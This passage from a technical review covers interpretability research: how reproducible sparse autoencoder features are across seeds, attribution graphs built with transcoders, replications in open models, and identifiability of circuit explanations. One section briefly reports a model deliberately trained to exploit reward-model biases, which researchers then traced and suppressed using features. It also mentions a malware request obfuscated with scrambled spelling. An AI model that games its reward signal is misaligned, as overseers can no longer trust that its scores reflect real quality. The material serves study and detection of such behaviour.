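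The choice between them makes little difference in real SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

The measured overlap between two SAEs can depend heavily on how a match is defined. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match features one-to-one by their encoder vectors and again by their decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this rule to an SAE trained on very little data and one trained on a hundred times as much. For 67% of features, the partner was the same in both matchings, but only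 2% also passed the cosine test. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean nearest-neighbour cosine, the fraction of features above 0.7, and the stricter shared fraction.

### How many features come back

An early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with different seeds learned similar features. The exception was a variant trained only to preserve the model's output, not to reconstruct any activations. Its features differed considerably between seeds, which suggests that many different sets of features can lead to the same output.

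TopK SAEs did much worse. Paulo and Belrose trained two 32,768-feature SAEs from different random seeds on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding seeds reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

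Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary (the SAE's list of features) or raised $k$, and rose with longer training. In GPT-2, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even when the number of active features was similar.

To measure how often individual features reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 features and $k = 64$. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Given the overall mean,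 the remaining 38% must have reappeared about 60% of the time on average.

The 75% and the 30% are averages of the same kind, because a mean reappearance rate is also the average share of one SAE's features that have a match in another. But the experiments behind them differ in almost every other respect:

| | The 30% result | The 75% result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of an MLP block | Residual stream |
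| Dictionary size | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Rule for a match | Same partner and a cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any feature |

Model and dictionary size cannot explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia-160M, the same model and dictionary sizes as in the 42% result. Depending on the layer, 53% to 57% of the features were stable, and the mean reappearance rate must be higher. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the type of activation, the looser rule for a match, and the training settings.

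Their results also complicate the finding that larger dictionaries agree less. They enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features in nine combinations of model and layer. The stable share of features fell in seven of them, but rose from 42% to 63% in one Pythia layer.

### More data helps, up to a point

In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens, so more training alone will not remove seed dependence.

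Too little data can make it much worse without showing up in the usual quality scores. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference from the start. Feature agreement, by the strict rule, was not:

| Activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
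| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These figures measure agreement between SAEs trained on different amounts of data, and they may overstate agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched feature has the same number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent weights, so the runs probably shared a seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think another team's success in matching features between adjacent layers probably depended on this.

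### What stable and unstable features do

Removing stable features from an SAE harms its reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing random groups of each kind. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features), so the team removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair, and the effect on both measures was still small.

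Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. An AI model wrote a short description of each feature, based on text that activates it. Unstable features were often about spelling, such as words that start with "Div". Stable ones were more often about phrases or grammar, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

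A good description of a feature is still weak evidence that another SAE will find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1, but its best match in the other SAE was an unrelated feature with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Even SAEs trained on a network with random weights can get high description scores. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature may recur across runs and still have the wrong description.

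### The same space, divided differently

Two SAEs can disagree about every feature and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one SAE learns the three coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns these directions:

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad u_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1)$$

Each $u$ has length 1, and the three are at right angles to each other, so they span the same three-dimensional space as the axes. But the cosine between any $u$ and any axis is either −1/3 or 2/3, so a matching test with a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches. With a threshold of 0.65, every feature would have a match.

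Sparsity often determines which set is better. The first SAE can represent the activation (3, 0, 0) with one feature. Writing it in terms of the $u$ vectors takes all three, as $-u_1 + 2u_2 + 2u_3$, and requires a negative strength, which these SAEs do not allow. If most activations lie along the axes, training should therefore find the axes. The ambiguity remains only where the data do not clearly favour one set of directions.

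Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, with 80 features pointing in all directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs nearly always recovered the 80 spread-out features. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs found much the same plane in each run.

The evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Unstable features are somewhat more concentrated, using the equivalent of 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also approximated another run's well. But 60% of the dimensions is still a large share of the space, and two sets of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. The team also trained a simple classifier on one run to recognise unstable features by their direction.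 It worked about as well on other runs, which is better evidence, so unstable features do seem to occupy a recognisable region. The team does not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

If the explanation is right, claims about a group of related features could be reproducible even when claims about the individual features are not.

### Features split as the dictionary grows

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. In one example, a small SAE has a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger SAE, that feature splits into three base64 features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

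Leask and colleagues ask whether there is a size at which SAEs find the right units. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones), and they argue that the sets SAEs find are neither complete nor atomic.

Researchers tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Features with no close counterpart, meaning a decoder cosine below 0.7, tended to improve the reconstruction. In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE (43%) had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the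 smaller SAE had cosines of only about 0.3.

The sparsity penalty can lead a larger SAE to learn combinations of features instead of atomic ones. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, even though they contain no new information.

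To look for such combinations in a real SAE, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check the decompositions, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features the parts came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

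The evidence against completeness is strong, at least for the smaller SAEs, but the evidence against atomicity is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the wrong options in the test were random features, which should be easy to rule out. This evidence also doesn't show that the language model itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Still, the results give researchers little reason to expect that larger dictionaries will eventually produce a single correct list of features.

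Features can split as a dictionary grows without becoming less reproducible. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a new method to train dictionaries of two sizes on the image model CLIP. A golden retriever feature in the smaller dictionary corresponded to six in the larger one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. About 9,000 of the larger dictionary's 12,288 features had close matches across seeds. So a list of features can be fairly repeatable at one size even if other lists are also reasonable.

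### The cost of more active features

The simplest way to get more stable features is to change the sparsity rule or lower $k$. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several options on the same GPT-2 layer, with 16,384 features each. Explained variance is the share of variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
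| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU autoencoders are the most stable but reconstruct worst. Poorer reconstruction does not fully explain their greater stability, because a ReLU autoencoder that explains almost as much variance as a TopK autoencoder is still considerably more stable, although it needs 91 active features to TopK's 32.

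Raising $k$ in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable, and also less reliable within a single SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. For rare features (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), the chance of staying active fell from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 49.7% at $k = 128$. Dictionary size changed that chance by less than two percentage points.

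This happens because, with a larger $k$, the lowest-scoring feature kept and the highest-scoring one left out often have nearly the same score, so a small change in wording can swap them. The gap between the two scores was below 0.01 for 10% of inputs at $k = 32$ and for 54% at $k = 128$. When the input was paraphrased, the active features closest to the cutoff were no longer active 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

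Huang and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that pushes a text's active features above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the figure for rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% on texts they had not used to develop the method, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The gain was only 1.7 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the figure fell by 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B. The percentages are hard to interpret because the team averaged each text's activations over its tokens before testing, although the SAEs had learned mostly from single tokens. Some rare features may also respond to particular words, and these should switch off when the words change.

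### Pooling, anchoring and ordering features

Other remedies are meant to improve stability without giving up reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They initialized a new SAE with these features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. Its feature descriptions scored slightly better (0.850 versus 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing features affects only the intended concept (0.258 versus 0.269, and 0.090 versus 0.107).

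The main drawback of pooling is that it requires training several SAEs to get one. Some of the chosen features also drifted towards less stable directions during the final training, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. The method selects features because they reappear in ordinary SAEs, so their reappearance is expected. Two teams that pooled separate runs could still end up with different features near the cutoff.

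Anchoring limits how much the random seed can affect features by tying them to the data. Fel and colleagues introduced it for vision models in 2025, requiring every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text but could not get competitive reconstruction.

Ordering methods train an SAE to reconstruct each activation from a few features first, then from progressively larger sets, so the features are not interchangeable. In the GPT-2 comparison, HierarchicalTopK, a method of this type, raised the share of stable features from 52% to 72% at $k = 64$, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

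Another approach groups features by how often they should be active. In an artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, it recovered 100% of the true features when the groups covered the right range of frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. Nobody knows the right range for a real model in advance.

Choi and colleagues replace the encoder, which normally estimates all the feature strengths in a single pass, often poorly. In artificial data, keeping a ReLU SAE's directions fixed and recalculating the strengths separately for each input raised their correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98. The new method recalculates the strengths for each input throughout training, and adds a penalty when two features that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

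They compared it with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models, using three seeds for each setting. Its average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.84, 17.6% higher than the mean of the six but only 1.9% higher than the best. Its gain over the best alternative was larger, at 13.3%, for how consistently matched features were active.

In one of their checks, a researcher who looked only at agreement between seeds would have picked the worse dictionary. Without the penalty and a step that corrects the feature strengths, the method had a higher agreement score on CLIP, at 0.84 instead of 0.78. But 9,270 of the 12,288 features in that version were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full version.

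The full method is much slower than a TopK SAE. With 12,288 features on Pythia-160M, training takes about ten times as long per token, and using the trained dictionary takes about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models and leave open whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

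## Attribution graphs and how much of a model's computation they capture

A list of features, even a stable one, does not explain how a model turns a prompt into an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing that process. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The method produces a separate attribution graph for each prompt.

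### Building a graph

An SAE rewrites activations but does not show how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same three parts (encoder, sparsity rule and decoder), but it takes in the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features stand in for the block's computation. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. If $a_k$ holds the strengths of the features in layer $k$, the predicted output of the block in layer $\ell$ is

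$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

where $W_{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions that layer $k$'s features write to layer $\ell$. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Haiku.

With a trained transcoder, the method has six steps:

1. Build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the outputs of all the MLP blocks. The attention heads stay as they are.
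2. Adapt it to one prompt. Freeze the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each other one) and the rescaling factors at their values in the original model. Then add an error term to each predicted output, equal to the true output minus the prediction.
3. Compute the effect of each feature, token and error term on every later feature and on the output.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
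5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
6. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

Freezing makes the third step simple, because the input to each feature becomes a plain sum. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how much of what $s$ writes reaches $t$ through the frozen network. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "capital" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 1, and an error term contributes 1. The total input is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and a sixth of it has no explanation, because nobody can interpret an error term or trace it further back.

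Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so Ameisen and colleagues group them. For example, one prompt activated three features for the word "digital" in different contexts, but the model was forming an acronym, so only the initial D mattered. They found no automatic grouping method that worked well enough in all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed one to reduce the manual work.

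### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by finding the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" features, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

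Lindsey and colleagues tested this by pushing groups of features to negative multiples of their normal strength in the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken and "Texas" features barely change |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives completions that are not capitals |
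| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studied a model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is the best evidence that the model identifies the state first and then its capital, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento.

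Some of the other agreement is nearly automatic, because the intervention holds MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features within that range must match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat knock-on effects, such as a changed answer, as the real test. However, they usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm the graph.

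### How much the features account for

Without error terms or frozen attention, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the 18-layer model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. The normalised reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with an average of 235.

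Adding the error terms makes the output match exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because they supply whatever the transcoder missed. Two scores measure how much they supply. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. Ameisen and colleagues compare both scores on an example prompt for their cross-layer transcoder and for per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer's MLP output.

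| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the answer starts in error terms. The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, probably because per-layer graphs have longer paths. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Errors compound along a path, so if they supply a fifth of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. Pruning a graph removes more of the computation. For one acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

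Neither score measures whether the replacement model works in the same way as the original. To test this, the team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The team also made the same changes in both models and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on the direction of the shift and much worse on its size, although they had better reconstruction and replacement scores.

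Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the rate is hard to quantify, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are a selection of those successes. One failure involved a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitalization and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

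### Why a head attends where it does

Because attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show how the model picked out that word. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

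Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem by splitting a head's attention score into pairs of features. If the position doing the attending has features with directions $u_i$ and strengths $a_i$, and the position it attends to has features with directions $v_j$ and strengths $b_j$, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

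where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Sorting the pairs by size shows which ones draw the head's attention. The team also measured how much each head contributed to each edge.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one set of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and later heads attend to names with that mark. When Kamath and colleagues removed the mark from the input to the important heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to do this for 3–10% of all heads, but for fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. This suggests that other heads compensate, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit.

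The team studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended and found attention heads that attended to "correct answer" features on the right option. They could change the model's choice by suppressing those features on that option and adding them to another. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the connections between tokens.

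The method uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study. It also does not automatically identify why a head did not attend to other positions, although attending more to one position means attending less to the others.

Other groups have tried different solutions. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained sparse replacements for attention as well as MLP blocks, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users build the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small, interpretable subspaces that contribute to attention scores in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model to use sparser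 attention. Across ten graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. However, these simpler graphs explain the modified model rather than the original GPT-2.

### Features that stay inactive

An attribution graph includes only active features, but a behaviour can depend on a feature being off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently invents an answer, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features were off.

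Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", and including any feature that was active in either. This works when the researcher already has an idea of what to compare. For other cases, Ameisen and colleagues suggest, as possible future work, ablating active features to see which inactive ones become active. A later circuit-tracing study by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, published on Neuronpedia, still lists the search for important suppressive edges as an open question.

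### Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens

Each graph explains the choice of one token, but refusing a request or pursuing a hidden goal takes many tokens. Researchers can work around this by choosing a token that reveals the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The team built a graph for the word "And", which opened such a verse, and found features for reward-model biases. Inhibiting these features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

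Not every behaviour has such a token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests starting the graph from a direction in the activations that represents an action, such as refusing, but notes that little work has done so.

A graph also describes only one run of the model, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The joint study does not resolve how to merge graphs from different prompts or whether the method can extend to contexts of thousands of tokens.

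### Repeating the work in open models

Outside researchers cannot check the graphs for Haiku directly, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they can look for the same mechanisms in open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) presents an open-source implementation of the method, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Three of the paper's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation and the fourth worked on it in an Anthropic fellowship, so the implementation is not fully independent. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions.

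Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas result in Google's Gemma-2 2B. They found "Texas" features in the graph, multiplied their strength by −4, and set the "California" features to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. An intervention this strong shows that these features can control the answer, but not how much they contribute at normal strength.

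They also reproduced a finding about languages. For the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Fact: Michael Jordan plays), the graph had separate features for basketball and Spanish. Suppressing the Spanish features made the model continue in English. According to the joint study, the implementations reproduced many of the original findings, but the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting, and error terms often blocked the important paths. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also processes images.

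Planning in poetry is the clearest example of a finding that did not recur in every case. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

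Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an internal representation of a future word as planning only if it caused the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

They found both in a simple grammar task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. "Accountant" features were active before the model produced the article. Removing features of this kind made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. The effects were much weaker when the team froze all other features, so the planned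 word acts largely through intermediate features such as "say an".

The results differed for rhyming couplets, where the team changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and let the models write the second. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original line's words did, so the test found no strong backward planning.

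This is compatible with the Haiku result, since Haiku is a more capable model and larger Qwen models came closer to backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also found features for specific upcoming words in a small minority of the largest model's couplets. Their automatic rule for identifying rhyme features missed some, which could have weakened the intervention. A test on larger open models would help, but few have public transcoders.

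### How the choice of transcoder affects the graph

The joint study compared transcoder designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though the gap was not large. The ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK activation functions all worked reasonably well.

A transcoder can match the model more closely without producing a better graph. Adding a direct linear connection from input to output lowered the reconstruction error in GPT-2 but did not improve replacement scores. In another test, further training the transcoders to match the original model's final predictions lowered the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

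The choice of transcoder can also change the mechanism that a researcher infers from the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of only "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer graph merges these into features in the first layer, which makes it much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also has "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism.

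Transcoder size also affects attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so different prompts can produce different nodes for what looks like the same step. Researchers train transcoders much as they train SAEs, so the random seed could also affect the graphs.

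A graph can pass intervention tests and still miss part of the structure, as happens with addition. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one route works out the last digit, using a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. When the team inhibited the features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Inhibiting the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Other researchers found that models represent numbers in a helix, and described addition as trigonometry. The joint study attributes the difference to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not its geometry, so a smooth curve can break up into many separate lookup features. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, with the lookup features as coarse and fine versions of the same calculation.

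## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

Experiments support two accounts of how language models add numbers, one involving lookup features and the other a helix. Whether further tests could decide between such accounts depends on identifiability, which means that unlimited data of the available kind could single out one explanation.

### Two circuits with equal scores

Suppose a network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when all three are 1. It contains two routes to the answer:

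$$p = a \text{ AND } b, \qquad r_1 = p \text{ AND } c$$

$$q = b \text{ AND } c, \qquad r_2 = a \text{ AND } q$$

The output is $r_1$ OR $r_2$. A researcher who keeps the first route and sets the second to 0 gets the right answer on all eight inputs, and so does one who keeps only the second route. Both circuits also pass a test of their intermediate step. On the input (0, 1, 1) the answer is 0, and forcing $p$ to 1 in the first circuit changes it to 1, as the first account predicts. Forcing $q$ to 1 on the input (1, 1, 0) does the same in the second circuit. The circuits have the same number of gates, so a preference for simplicity does not help to choose between them.

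The tests cover every input, so there is no sampling noise. In a language model, more prompts would make each circuit's score more precise and should reduce the bootstrap instability described earlier, but they would not break an exact tie. The completeness test is more useful, because removing the first route from both the circuit and the full network stops the circuit from working but not the network. Both routes run, so a program that returns one small circuit will report only one of them.

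*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general definition. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network (such as "what happens if this component is ablated?"), a set of candidate explanations, and a measure of error $D$. The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the questions $q$:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

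The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest risk, counting candidates as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the example above, both circuits have a risk of zero when the only question is whether a circuit works alone.

The paper gives two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. The candidate explanations may be too flexible, and the remedy is to restrict them. Or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient, and researchers then need to ask more varied questions, usually through more targeted interventions. If some candidate matches the answers to all the questions exactly, asking fewer questions cannot help, because every explanation that fitted before will still fit.

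### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such ties are. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in two directions. In the first, which started from circuits, they ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and kept those that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs, a cut between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, while a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. They counted a reading only if its gates also fitted together from layer to layer.

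The second search started from a formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Each group was tested with an interchange intervention, which replaces the neurons' activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as the formula predicts. The team tried two of the 56 formulas of suitable depth on this network.

| Search | What passed perfectly |
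|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 in total, an average of 536 per circuit |
| Places in the network for the two formulas | 159, with some for each formula |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for a formula. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

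These counts overstate the number of distinct explanations. Adding one harmless connection to a working circuit produces another that is counted separately, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Méloux and colleagues partly addressed this with a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its final part, with three inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, contained 3,209 circuits that worked on the real data passing through it. But that part is still tiny, and nobody can carry out such a search in a language model. The researchers accept that the problem may not appear at larger scale, but argue that anyone who believes it does not appear there needs to show why.

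### When several explanations are good enough

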